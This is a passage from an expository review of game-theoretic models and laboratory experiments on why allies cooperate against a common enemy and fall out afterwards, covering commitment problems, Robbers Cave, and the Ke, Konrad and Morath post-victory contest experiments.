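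The outcome changes if the powers are 4, 4 and 5. The two equal factions together have 8 of the 13 units, enough to remove the strongest. Afterwards each has exactly half the remaining power, which isn't enough to remove the other, so they can safely combine.

Having more power can thus be a disadvantage. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest faction cannot promise to leave a partner alone, but it can make itself unable to attack one by giving up one unit of power. It would then match faction 4, and the two could safely remove faction 3. The strongest faction's share of the gains would rise from 42% to 50%, and faction 4 would agree because its share would rise from 33% to 50%.

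A larger alliance can also be safer than a smaller one. Suppose factions with powers of 5 and 6 face an enemy with a power of 10. Together they could remove it, but the stronger faction would then remove the weaker one, so the weaker one refuses to help and the enemy survives. If factions with powers of 3, 4 and 5 face the same enemy, their combined power of 12 is enough to remove it. None of them can then safely turn on another, because it would need a partner's help, and the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker.

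The number of members matters even when the factions are almost equally strong. Three such factions can trust each other, but adding a fourth makes the coalition unstable, because three members could remove the other one and then remain together. Coalitions of five or six face the same danger. A coalition of seven is stable, because it would take at least four members to remove the others, and no group of four, five or six would be stable afterwards. If one of the seven dies or leaves, the remaining six become a danger to each other even though their aims haven't changed.

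These conclusions assume that victory is certain and that fighting destroys little of the gains. After factions 3 and 4 have removed faction 5, faction 4 has a claim to four-sevenths of the gains and can get the rest by removing faction 3. If that second fight would destroy more than three-sevenths of the gains, faction 4 would do better to leave faction 3 alone. Faction 3 could then safely join faction 4 against faction 5.

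### Why a weaker ally may want the enemy to survive

The same reasoning implies that a weaker ally can end up worse off by defeating the common enemy. Suppose two allies with powers of 3 and 4 face such an enemy. If the enemy's power is above 7, it can remove them both, so they have good reason to weaken it. If its power falls below 1, the stronger ally has more than half of the total power and no longer needs an ally. Between those limits, no single faction can remove the other two. If two factions joined to remove the third, the stronger of the pair would usually no longer need the weaker, except where two powers are exactly equal.

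Faction 3 therefore wants the enemy to be weaker than the two allies together but no weaker than the difference in power between them. It may be an enthusiastic partner until the enemy is that weak. It then has a reason to slow down, let the enemy escape or argue for a negotiated peace, because it sees the enemy as its only protection against its ally. Its partner may take this for laziness or treachery.

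A stronger ally may have the opposite preference. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that deterring an enemy means paying for weapons every year, whereas eliminating it might end that expense. If deterrence costs the stronger ally 5 a year and its discount factor is 0.9, the total cost in today's terms is 50. A war that costs 30 and is certain to destroy the enemy would then be worth fighting. The weaker ally would also lose the stronger ally's protection, so the two may disagree about ending the threat even if they agree about how dangerous it is.

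Money can have the same effect as protection. *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat 2011) models governments that receive American military aid to fight terrorists on their territory and lose it once the problem is over. Such a government has little incentive to defeat the terrorists quickly. Suppose the aid is worth 3 units a year to the government and the terrorists do 2 units of damage a year. Each further year of fighting leaves the government 1 unit better off, so with a discount factor of 0.9 an endless campaign is worth 10 units. To end the campaign, a donor would have to offer more than 10 units for victory.

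An ally with this incentive wants the enemy to last, though not necessarily to win or even to do well. Its effort may look entirely sincere as long as the danger is serious, so its partners can learn more from how it behaves near the end of the war than at the beginning.

### When one ally is gaining strength

Factions in the coalition model keep the same power unless they choose to give some up, but in a real alliance one partner may be growing stronger while the other declines. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why two sides in this position might fight when both know that fighting would harm them. Both would be better off agreeing to something close to the war's likely result and avoiding the destruction. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a side cannot make a promise that it will still have reason to keep later.

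Suppose two allies have won a prize worth 100 but can divide it only after their relative power has shifted. The declining ally would win a fight for the prize with 60% probability now and 30% probability later, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the declining ally. If they wait, the rising ally can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight, so it will not accept a smaller share. That leaves at most 40 for the declining ally, which does better by attacking now.

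Both allies would do better if the rising ally could bind itself to hand over 55 after the shift. It would keep 45 instead of 30, and its partner would get 55 instead of 50. But after the shift, the rising ally could get at least 60 by threatening to fight. The declining ally knows this, so it doesn't believe the promise, even if the rising ally is sincere when making it.

Powell found the same comparison behind several apparently different causes of war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. Here the surplus is 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, the combined cost of a fight, while the amount the rising ally can secure by fighting increases by 30, from 30 to 60. If the declining ally's later chance of winning were 40% instead of 30%, that increase would be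 only 20, and the declining ally could hope for as much by waiting as by attacking. Raising the cost of fighting to 15 for each side at either date would have the same effect, because the surplus would then be 30.

When the allies divide a continuing stream of benefits instead of a single prize, Powell's comparison applies to the shift in each period, so the same total decline is less dangerous if it happens gradually. The stronger side can take more of the benefits early, while its threats are still effective, and accept less later.

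The two allies in this example understand each other perfectly, and both would like to avoid a war. Fearon stressed that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. Better communication cannot solve this problem, because the declining ally already knows what its partner will have reason to do.

The declining ally has a commitment problem too. Fearon observed that its bargaining position would weaken less if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. With these numbers, that would help only a little. Even then, the declining ally could get at most 40, because the rising ally would rather fight than keep less than 60.

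Repeated dealings may not help either. In the repeated defence game, a town cooperates because its neighbour can punish it in later rounds, which requires the neighbour to survive. Fearon compares cases where the neighbour might not survive to a meeting of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who is killed cannot retaliate, however many times the two would otherwise have met.

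An advantage in striking first creates a similar difficulty, even between allies of equal and stable strength. Suppose an ally that attacks by surprise wins with 65% probability, and each side again loses 10 by fighting. Either ally would then expect 55 from a surprise attack. No division of 100 can give both 55, so neither can safely rely on the other to keep the peace. If a surprise attack won with a probability of 60% or less, an equal division would satisfy both. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because an ally that keeps talking gives its partner the chance to strike first.

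Dividing the spoils may itself shift the balance of power, because a mountain pass or an oilfield strengthens whoever holds it. In a model that Powell describes, a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance only slightly. War can break out when a single concession changes the balance suddenly, but the change must be large if war would destroy a substantial share of what is at stake.

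A shared threat can delay this kind of fight. While the enemy is still dangerous, allies who attack each other also expose themselves to it. If this raised the declining ally's losses in an early fight from 10 to 20, attacking would be worth 40, no more than it could expect from waiting. The alliance might then hold, though its future terms would keep getting worse for the declining ally. If the enemy faded before the shift in power was complete, the losses from an early fight would fall back to 10, and the declining ally would have a reason to attack. An alliance in which power is shifting may therefore be in most danger while the threat is receding, before the rising ally is strong enough to impose its terms.

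### What would make the allies' promises believable

In all three models, binding promises would change the outcome. The contest allies would no longer lose half the prize in a fight, the weaker faction could trust the stronger one, and the rising ally could guarantee its partner a fair share. Promises that can be broken do much less. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* studies a game where one side can pay the other to avoid a conflict. If offers are binding, the two sides settle on terms that strongly favour the proposer. When the proposer can break its word, it offers nothing and the conflict always happens, at least if both sides care only about their own payoffs.

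The contest allies might not need a binding promise if they can choose to share. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) gave allies who won the 450 a choice between splitting it equally and fighting over it. Splitting gives each ally 225 and fighting is worth only 112.5 to each, so players who want as much money as possible will split, although not everyone in the experiment did. Because such players foresee the split, they spend 50 against the enemy instead of 18. In theory, an unequal split can work too, as long as each ally gets more than the quarter of the prize they would expect from a fight between equals.

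The pessimistic result of Esteban and Sákovics therefore depends on the winners being unable to divide the gains peacefully. An indivisible prize, such as a throne, could prevent a peaceful division, but Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem too. The contest allies could toss a coin for the throne, which would give each an even chance of 450 without spending 112.5 on a fight. But the loser of the toss would have nothing and could still expect 112.5 from fighting for the throne. Only a binding agreement to respect the toss would solve this problem.

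An outside enforcer could make the allies' promises credible. In the example with shifting power, the rising ally could demand as much as 80 after the shift, because its partner would expect only 20 from a fight. To hold the rising ally to a promise to take only 50, an enforcer would have to impose a penalty of more than 30 for breaking it. The enforcer must also be strong enough to impose that penalty on a winner of the war and have a reason to do so. If a powerful enemy had been restraining the allies, its defeat removes that restraint too.

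The allies can also reduce how much they need to trust each other. The rising ally could give the declining ally 30 before the shift. Even if the rising ally then took 80 of the prize, the declining ally would have a total of 50, as much as it could expect from fighting now, and the rising ally would keep 50 instead of 30. Fearon adds that a rising state may have an incentive to transfer or limit some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. He suggests that this explains the old diplomatic practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Such a transfer works because the recipient can use what it receives without relying on a promise, but the rising ally must have something to hand over before it becomes strong.

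Allies who never have to divide a common prize avoid much of the problem. In *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, Shah and Marden (2026) study the kind of game that Rietzke and Roberson modelled, in which two players face the same enemy on separate battlefields. Each player keeps what it wins, and the players can transfer both resources and contests to each other. In almost every version of the game, some combination of resource and contest transfers benefits both players.

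A richer player can even gain by giving resources away. In one of Shah and Marden's examples, the adversary has a budget of 1. The poorer player has a budget of 0.4 and competes in contests worth 12, while the richer player has 1.6 and competes in contests worth 10. Under their formulas, the poorer player's expected payoff is about 2.7 and the richer player's is about 9.6. If the richer player gives the poorer one 0.2 of its budget, the adversary's best response is to spend its whole budget against the poorer player. The poorer player's payoff still rises to 3.6, and the richer player's rises to 10 because the adversary leaves that player's contests undefended. Neither player has to keep a promise afterwards, because the transfer happens before the fighting and there are no joint winnings to divide. The game also ends after the fighting, so the donor need not worry that its partner will later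 use the gift against it.

Trade could keep the two towns from betraying each other, and it can also stabilise larger groups of allies. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2014) modelled countries that form alliances only if the alliances serve a purpose. They found that without trade, no pattern of alliances is both peaceful and stable, whatever the countries' relative strengths. Alliances are costly, so countries drop those they don't need for protection. This leaves each country with few allies, some of which may then be able to join forces and defeat it. Trade can make peaceful networks stable in two ways. It gives countries a reason to keep alliances they don't currently need for defence, which leaves more allies available to help a victim. It also makes attacking an ally less profitable, because the attacker would lose the trade.

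In the example with shifting power, trade worth 5 to each ally would have the same effect as raising the cost of a fight from 10 to 15, provided that any fight ended the trade. The rising ally would accept 55 of the prize because it would also keep trade worth 5. The declining ally could then get at most 45 plus 5 from trade, which equals what it would get by attacking now. Peace would therefore match attacking only if the declining ally got the best terms available, though trade worth more than 5 would let it accept worse ones. Trade offers no such protection if the winner of a fight can seize the mines and ports and carry on the business alone.

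## Laboratory experiments while the threat lasts

Experiments can test whether people respond to a shared threat as the models predict. In most of them, researchers assign strangers to groups and pay everyone in money, so the participants have few differences in values to set aside. The sessions usually end while the opponent or danger is still present, so they provide little evidence about whether cooperation lasts.

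### Robbers Cave

The best-known study of conflict and cooperation between groups took place in 1954 at a boys' summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) explains that the researchers chose boys who were as alike as possible. The boys were about 11, did well at school, came from stable families with similar incomes and religious backgrounds, and had never met. The researchers posed as camp staff. Twenty boys stayed to the end, 11 in a group called the Rattlers and 9 in the Eagles.

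The two groups first lived apart, and each developed its own leaders and customs. The researchers then held a tournament with prizes only for the winning group. The boys began to insult each other and raid each other's cabins, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

Muzafer Sherif, the social psychologist who led the Robbers Cave study, reported in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that a common enemy had united groups at an earlier camp in 1949. He did not use one at Robbers Cave because he thought that uniting some groups against others would lead to larger conflicts in the long run. Instead, he gave the boys "superordinate goals", which both groups badly wanted to reach but neither could reach alone. Robbers Cave therefore tested shared tasks, only some of which resembled a shared threat.

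The researchers first brought the groups together for meals, films and fireworks, but these meetings led to more insults and to food fights. The staff then secretly cut off the camp's drinking water by closing a valve at the tank, and blocked the tank's tap with sacking. Boys from both groups searched the pipeline and took turns trying to clear the tap. When the water came through, everyone celebrated, and the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had not brought their canteens. Their cooperation against the shared danger ended within a few hours of the danger passing, when the two groups threw food at each other again at supper that evening.

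Further tasks had a greater effect. The groups pooled their money to rent a film, and they twice used their tug-of-war rope to pull a food truck that supposedly would not start. On the last evening they entertained each other around a campfire, although no task required it. On the way home, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for both groups. The table compares the boys' attitudes after the tournament and after the shared tasks.

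| Measure | Rattlers, before | Rattlers, after | Eagles, before | Eagles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of friendship choices that went to the other group | 6% | 36% | 8% | About 25% |
| Share of most disliked boys who were in the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47% |
| Share of ratings of the other group that were unfavourable | 53% | 5% | 77% | 23% |

The improvement was large, but the researchers had no comparison camp without the shared tasks. The meetings without a common goal always came first, so some of the improvement may be due to the passage of time. The boys also went home the day after the last planned task, so the study cannot show whether their friendships would have survived another tournament.

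Later critics questioned how much of the conflict came from the boys. Perry interviewed former campers and staff for *The view from the boys* (2014). O. J. Harvey, who organised the camp, told her that staff had let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the homesick boys would leave if they lost. Staff also manipulated scores to increase the rivalry and supplied the matches for burning flags. At a similar camp in 1953, some staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. Sherif later dismissed that camp as a failure.

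Perry also cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point that the camps contained three groups, because the staff were a group too. In 1953 both teams accused the staff of favouritism, so the boys may have had a common enemy in the staff. To avoid being blamed for the water shortage at Robbers Cave, the staff told the boys that vandals had damaged the water system in the past.

The 1953 boys had a chance to make friends before the researchers divided them into groups. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, argue that this gave them a shared identity, which kept the later competition friendly. They think the failed camp is informative because it contrasts with Robbers Cave. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) tested Sherif's ideas with scouts who already knew each other. They found that solidarity within the groups fell during camp instead of rising, but they also found substantial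 support for his claim that individuals respond to appeals for cooperation between groups. The effects of rivalry seem to depend partly on people's earlier relationships, which Sherif had deliberately excluded at Robbers Cave.

### Competition between groups

Economists and biologists have studied rivalry with simpler games, in which they can calculate what each player gains by cooperating. For *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (2008), Puurtinen and Mappes recruited 192 students at a Finnish university. In each round, four players received 20 units of money each and decided how much to put into a group project. The experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally among the four. Each unit a player contributed returned only half a unit to that player, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, although everyone would earn twice as much if they all contributed everything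 as they would if nobody contributed.

In the other version of the game, the experimenters paired each group with a rival. The group with higher earnings received twice the difference between the two groups' earnings, and the other group lost the same amount. Contributing 1 unit raised a group's total earnings by 1, so the competition added another 2 units to the group's result, or half a unit per member. This offset the half unit that a contributor otherwise lost. Contributing now cost the player nothing, gave each of the other three members 1 unit, and took half a unit from each of the four rivals.

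All the students played ten rounds of each version, with new group members every round. They earned an average of 333 units with competition and 251 without it. Average earnings rise one for one with average contributions, so players must have contributed about two-thirds of their money with competition and about a quarter without it. Contributions fell from round to round in the ordinary game but stayed almost constant when groups competed.

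Most of this could be a response to the payoffs, since competition meant that contributing was no longer a sacrifice. But the students also reported more anger at group members who contributed less than they did and, to a lesser extent, more guilt when they earned more than the others. They had no way to punish anyone, and their groups changed every round. Half of the sessions began with competition and then removed it, but this was a poor test of lasting cooperation because no group stayed together long enough to develop loyalty.

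Some experiments suggest that an outside group can encourage cooperation without being a threat. In *The Inter-Group Comparison*, Böhm and Rockenbach (2013) gave some groups information about another group's contributions as well as their own. The comparison increased cooperation, even though the groups' payoffs did not depend on each other. The unpaid competition in *Unity through rivalry* supports the same conclusion. Experiments that compare rivalry with no rivalry may therefore overstate how much of the effect comes from danger.

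*In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, by De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, used a game to separate defence from attack. The 276 participants played in groups of six, with three attackers against three defenders. Each player received 20 units and could spend some of them on their side's fighting strength. If the attackers spent more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, all six players kept what they had not spent.

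If players are self-interested, theory predicts that both sides will spend about 10 units on average and that about 32% of attacks will succeed. The defenders spent slightly more than predicted and the attackers spent less. Only 22.5% of attacks succeeded. The defenders' contributions were also more even. Allowing players to punish members of their own group increased spending by attackers but not by defenders. Letting group members decide one after another, so that each could see the earlier decisions, raised the attackers' success rate from 20% to 35%.

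People thus seem to cooperate more readily to protect what they have than to take from others. This supports the common-enemy effect, but it also suggests that allies may find it harder to work together when they switch from defending themselves to pursuing a beaten enemy. The experiment did not test that change directly, because players kept the same roles throughout. It also compared defenders only with attackers, not with a group that had no opponent.

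Groups competing for a prize often put in more than twice the effort that theory predicts. In *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025) examined whether people's feelings about their teammates and rivals affect this effort. Groups of three competed for a prize that all members of the winning group shared. Some participants had live teammates and live rivals, some had live teammates but competed against decisions recorded in earlier sessions, and some had recorded teammates and recorded rivals. The recordings kept the strategic problem almost the same, but participants could not help or harm the people who had made the recorded decisions.

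Overall effort did not differ between these conditions, which surprised the researchers. Participants with live teammates and recorded rivals were more concerned about their own payoffs, perhaps because they compared themselves with their teammates. Live rivals partly shifted participants' attention to the group's payoff. These differences were weaker when participants knew that each group's members shared an identity created by the researchers and named after a painter, Klee or Kandinsky.

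The null result is evidence against the idea that people need a live enemy to work hard for their group. It does not show that competition has no effect, because every participant was in a contest. Chowdhury and colleagues cite other evidence that competition improves coordination within groups, including a 2002 experiment by Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel.

### A shared danger without an enemy

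Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 to study cooperation against dangerous climate change. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group had to raise €120 by the end. If the group succeeded, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it failed, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

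A player's fair share was €20. The table shows what each player could expect to keep if everyone contributed that amount and if nobody contributed anything.

| Probability of loss if the group fails | Everyone contributes €20 | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

When the risk is 90%, a player who expects the other five to contribute €20 each should do the same. But nobody can raise €120 alone with €40, so a player who expects the others to contribute nothing should contribute nothing too. This is the same problem of trust as in the stag hunt. When the risk is 10%, even a player whose contribution would save the group does better to keep the money.

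Most groups failed to reach the target, and even when the risk was 90%, only about half succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that players contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups fell just short of the target. Narrow failures left players worst off. If a group raised €118, for example, each player would have about €20 left and a 90% chance of losing it. Each could therefore expect to keep about €2, half as much as if nobody had contributed.

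This is better evidence than most that a greater danger increases cooperation, because the game stayed the same while the risk varied. It also shows that a severe danger isn't enough to ensure cooperation. The risk was constant within each game, so the experiment did not test what a group would do as the danger faded. The payoffs suggest, however, that cooperation could end well before the danger does. Once the risk falls below 50%, the players do better on average by accepting it than by paying to remove it.

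### Why repeated dealings and group competition work better together

People often cooperate with strangers they don't expect to meet again. One evolutionary explanation is that humans evolved in small groups, where most people met repeatedly, so people today still treat a stranger from their own group as a possible long-term partner. Another is that cooperative groups defeated selfish ones. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) tested the two explanations separately and together, using simulations and a field experiment.

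In their model, two players each have 1 unit in every round. The first player gives any part of it to the second, who receives double. The second then gives something back, which also doubles. Each player inherits a strategy consisting of a first gift and a rule for responding to the partner's most recent gift. Successful strategies spread over generations, and random mutations introduce new ones.

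Three types of response rule are important. An escalating player gives more than it was given whenever it can, and a de-escalating player gives less. An ambiguous player responds to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones. The table gives an example of each, assuming that responses change evenly between the two extremes.

| Type of response | Gift after receiving nothing | Gift after the partner gives everything | Gifts between two such players eventually approach |
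|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| De-escalating | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Repeated interactions initially favour escalating players, who make large first gifts and soon cooperate fully. Each then earns 2 per round, because it gives away its own unit and receives double its partner's. An ambiguous player who meets the escalating player in the table eventually earns about 1.77 per round, so it has no advantage. But if the escalating player is more lenient and gives 0.6 after receiving nothing, the ambiguous player earns about 2.05, more than escalating players earn with each other.

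When everyone cooperates fully from the start, strict and lenient escalating players behave almost identically. Natural selection therefore has little effect on how lenient they are, and the population can drift towards leniency by chance. Efferson and colleagues found that even a tiny drift often let ambiguous players spread. De-escalating players then replaced them, and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation collapsed even when everyone in the first generation reciprocated perfectly, and playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made little difference. Repeated interactions sustained cooperation only when the model excluded ambiguous strategies.

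Competition between groups also didn't reliably support cooperation by itself. The simulations divided each population into 40 groups of 24 and sometimes made two groups compete. The winner replaced the loser with a new group descended from itself. This supported cooperation only if few individuals moved between groups, the richer group was very likely to win, and individuals moved before playing the game. If they moved afterwards, they took the gains from cooperation with them, which left their old group poorer and less likely to win. Movement also made the groups more alike, so competition had fewer differences to act on. In some versions, cooperative groups also had to compete against their own equally cooperative descendants.

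Combining repeated interactions with competition between groups was often "super-additive", meaning that it produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repeated interactions made cooperation within a group profitable but fragile. When cooperation in one group began to decay, the group became poorer and was more likely to lose to a group that still cooperated. Competition could therefore preserve cooperation that repeated interactions had created, even where competition alone could not have created any. This worked even though differences between groups accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the total variation in strategies.

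Efferson and colleagues tested 936 combinations of assumptions, with 50 simulated populations for each. The combined mechanism produced high cooperation under a much wider range of conditions than either mechanism alone, though not under all of them. It also produced a distinctive pattern in which players made large first gifts to members of their own group and escalated, but made small first gifts to outsiders and de-escalated.

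The researchers looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Each player received five kina, about half of what a labourer earns on a good day. The first player could give any whole number of kina to the second, and the experimenter doubled the gift. Before learning how much the first player had given, the second said how much they would return for each possible gift, and the experimenter doubled the return too. Players knew their partner's group but not who the partner was. Judging from the statistical tests, there were about 70 players in each role.

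First players gave more to members of their own group than to outsiders, with about six times the odds of a larger gift. Second players also returned more to their own group, escalating with its members and de-escalating with outsiders, as the combined model predicts. In the simulations, neither repeated interactions nor group competition alone reliably produced this pattern.

The two groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any hostility between them. The experiment involved no contest or threat, so the players' preference for their own group did not depend on a present enemy. Past competition may have shaped this preference, as Efferson and colleagues argue, but local customs or more frequent contact within each group could also have contributed. The researchers did not vary the groups' history, so they could not separate these explanations.

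If the model is right, habits of cooperation can outlast a particular conflict, but if competition between groups ends permanently, even a population of perfect reciprocators eventually stops cooperating, over generations. The cooperation that competition preserves is also mostly within groups, so the model gives little reason to expect that separate groups with different aims would keep cooperating after defeating a common enemy.

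## Laboratory experiments after the enemy is beaten

Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath ran two experiments at the University of Munich that continued past the enemy's defeat, which made it possible to observe how allies treat each other after a victory. Both used the contest between two allies and a lone enemy. A beaten enemy took no further part in the round, so the only remaining threat to each ally was the other. The players were anonymous students, and the computer rematched them at random every round.

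### Former allies and strangers

*Brothers in arms* tests the prediction that allies who expect to fight each other over a prize of 450 tokens put less effort into winning it than allies who will split it equally. It also compares former allies with pairs of strangers who fight for the same prize without having faced an enemy together. If fighting side by side creates solidarity, former allies should fight each other less fiercely than strangers do.

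The study went through several versions, and their conclusions differ. Ke and colleagues reported results from 240 participants in a 2010 working paper. The table compares average efforts in the last six of the experiment's 12 rounds with the efforts that theory predicts for players who care only about money.

| What happens if the allies win | Allies' joint effort, predicted | Allies' joint effort, actual | Enemy's effort, predicted | Enemy's effort, actual |
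|---|---|---|---|---|
| They split the prize | 50 | 148 | 100 | 137 |
| They fight over the prize | 18 | 134 | 72 | 165 |

The prospect of a quarrel should have reduced the allies' effort by almost two-thirds, but their effort fell by only about a tenth, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The players did respond to money, since doubling the prize in an additional version of the experiment roughly doubled their effort. Ke and colleagues suggested that some players enjoyed winning for its own sake, or liked the contest enough to want a second one. An ally might also have spent heavily against the enemy to warn its partner how hard it would fight later. In a questionnaire, however, 48% of those who expected to fight their partner said they had tried to contribute less than the partner did, compared with about a third of those who expected to share.

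When the victors had to fight each other, each spent about 172 tokens in the later rounds, while strangers spent about 180, a difference that was also not statistically significant. Both figures are far above the 112.5 that theory predicts. A player who spends 172 for an even chance of winning 450 gains only 53 on average.

In the questionnaire, 37.5% of former allies said they had tried to keep their efforts low so that both players would earn more, compared with 16.7% of strangers. This faintly suggests solidarity among former allies, but the second figure represents only four of the 24 strangers, and the two groups' average efforts hardly differed.

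In the first six rounds, players spent about a quarter of a token more against their partner for every extra token the partner had contributed to the joint fight against the enemy. Ke and colleagues think the players took a partner's high effort as a sign that the partner would fight hard against them too.

Ke and colleagues repeated the original conclusions in a 2011 version, but at a 2012 conference they gave different answers to both questions. They reported that former allies fight "even more vigorously" than strangers, and that allies who expect this put less effort into beating the enemy. The article published in 2013 kept these conclusions.

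It is unclear what changed between the versions. The 2010 comparison with strangers relied on a single session, so more sessions could easily have changed the result. The Max Planck Society reported in its press release on the published study, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), that two allies together made only half as much effort as the enemy, even when they knew they would split the prize. In the 2010 data, the two together made slightly more effort than the enemy. If the release is accurate, the later conclusions must rest on substantially different data. But each ally alone made about half the enemy's effort in 2010, so the Society may have confused individual effort with joint effort.

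Both versions contradict the idea that a shared victory makes former allies gentler with each other. The claim that they are fiercer than strangers is less secure, since it appeared only in the later versions. People overspend in almost every contest of this kind, so the high spending is not evidence of special bitterness between former allies. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reports median overspending of 72% of the predicted effort in a sample of 30 experiments with individual contestants. The former allies in the 2010 data overspent by 53%, and the strangers by 60%.

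### Giving the victors a choice

*Brothers in arms* measures how hard former allies fight when they have to, but not how often they would choose to fight. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke and colleagues let the victors choose between splitting the prize and competing for it. The 282 participants played 24 rounds each. The two allies chose separately, and the instructions never called the competition a fight. If their choices differed, they had to compete nine times out of ten, so either could usually start a fight without the other's consent.

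The experiment had four versions. In the basic one, a peaceful settlement gave each ally half the prize. In another, the shares were 70% and 30%. In the other two, the split was equal, but the allies were first asked to declare whether they intended to share or fight. These declarations were non-binding, and were private in one version and public in the other. The table gives the results. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), the published version of the paper, reports the same findings about unequal shares, declarations and contributions.

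| Version | Declarations in favour of sharing | Winners who chose to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | None made | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 split | None made | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, private declarations | 80.9% | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, public declarations | 88.9% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

When an equal split was on offer, about three in four winning alliances avoided a fight. Across all versions of the experiment, former allies who fought each other spent an average of 165 tokens each, or 330 together, on a prize of 450. That left each with an expected 60 tokens, compared with 225 from an equal split.

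The share of alliances that fought was much higher than the share of players who wanted to fight, because one player was usually enough to start a fight. Larger alliances could therefore be more fragile. If any member of a five-player alliance could force a fight, and members chose to fight as often as these players did, the alliance would break up about half the time.

### Unequal shares

More than half of the winning alliances fought when the split was unequal. Players who wanted as much money as possible should have accepted it, just as they would an equal split, because even the smaller share, 135 tokens, was worth more than a fight. Given the efforts people actually made, accepting was an even better choice than in theory.

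The players with the smaller share were mostly responsible. After allowing for other differences between the players, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than players offered an equal split, while those with the larger share were about 11 points less likely. Many players with the larger share would have settled but had to fight because their partners refused.

Ke and colleagues had expected this result. If people care about how much they have relative to others, a player may prefer a fair fight that leaves both poorer to a settlement that leaves the other much richer. Ke and colleagues also mention spite and the enjoyment of winning as possible motives. The theory of contests between allies suggests that allies will settle if each is offered more than it could gain by fighting. Whichever explanation is correct, such an offer is not enough, and the settlement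 may also have to seem fair.

In the experiment, a random draw decided which ally would get the larger share, and the players learned the result only after their victory. Allies might accept unequal shares more readily if the larger one rewarded a larger contribution. But tying shares to contributions could also make things worse by giving the allies something else to argue about.

The danger of a later fight also seems to have weakened the alliance during the war. In the second half of the experiment, players who could expect an equal split put an average of about 54 tokens into beating the enemy, and those who faced a 70/30 split put in about 17 fewer. Over all 24 rounds, alliances won 48% of their contests under the equal rule and 42% under the unequal rule. The drop in effort is evidence from a separate experiment that supports the published conclusion of *Brothers in arms* that an expected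 quarrel discourages allies. It isn't decisive, because a cautious player may put less effort into winning an even chance of 135 or 315 tokens than into winning a certain 225, even if nobody is going to fight.

### Promises made before the war

The public declarations did not make peace more likely. Almost nine in ten were promises to share, but 25.4% of the winning alliances fought, about the same as when nobody promised anything.

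The rates of broken promises may explain this. About 11% of winners who had publicly promised to share chose to fight instead, compared with 13.6% of winners when there were no declarations, so a partner could infer very little from a promise to share. Nearly three-quarters of the players who chose to fight in the public version had promised not to. When declarations were private, only about a third of those who chose to fight had said they would share, presumably because there was nobody to mislead.

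Players who planned to fight their partner for the prize had a good reason to hide it. When a player publicly announced an intention to fight, the partner put about 31 tokens less into beating the enemy. A player who promised to share avoided this loss and faced no penalty for fighting later. Players who privately said they intended to fight put about 40 tokens more into the joint contest than those who privately said they would share, so an unusually hard-working ally might have been planning to take the whole prize.

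Promises had so little effect partly because Ke and colleagues removed most reasons to keep them. Partners were anonymous and changed every round, so a player who broke a promise could make the same promise to someone else minutes later. Some political scientists think non-aggression pacts work because a state that breaks one damages its reputation. The experiment didn't test that idea, but its results suggest that promises won't hold an alliance together unless breaking them has a consequence like this.

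### Who did more of the fighting

Players who had contributed more than their partners to the victory were more likely to choose a fight over a peaceful split. The effect was modest, at about 0.1 percentage points for each token of difference, or 10 points for a difference of 100 tokens. When former allies fought, each also spent about a third of a token more on the fight for each token of difference between their contributions.

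Ke and colleagues suggest that the harder-working players may have felt entitled to more of the prize, wanted to punish a partner who had contributed too little, or hoped to recover what they had spent. The experiment can't distinguish between these motives. Players also chose their own contributions, so part of the pattern may arise because competitive people work harder in both contests.

These results suggest that free riding during the war does more damage than the usual theory implies. In a model where players care only about money, an ally's past contribution should not affect what it does next. But if people remember who contributed, holding back may weaken the alliance against its enemy and later make peace between the victors less likely.

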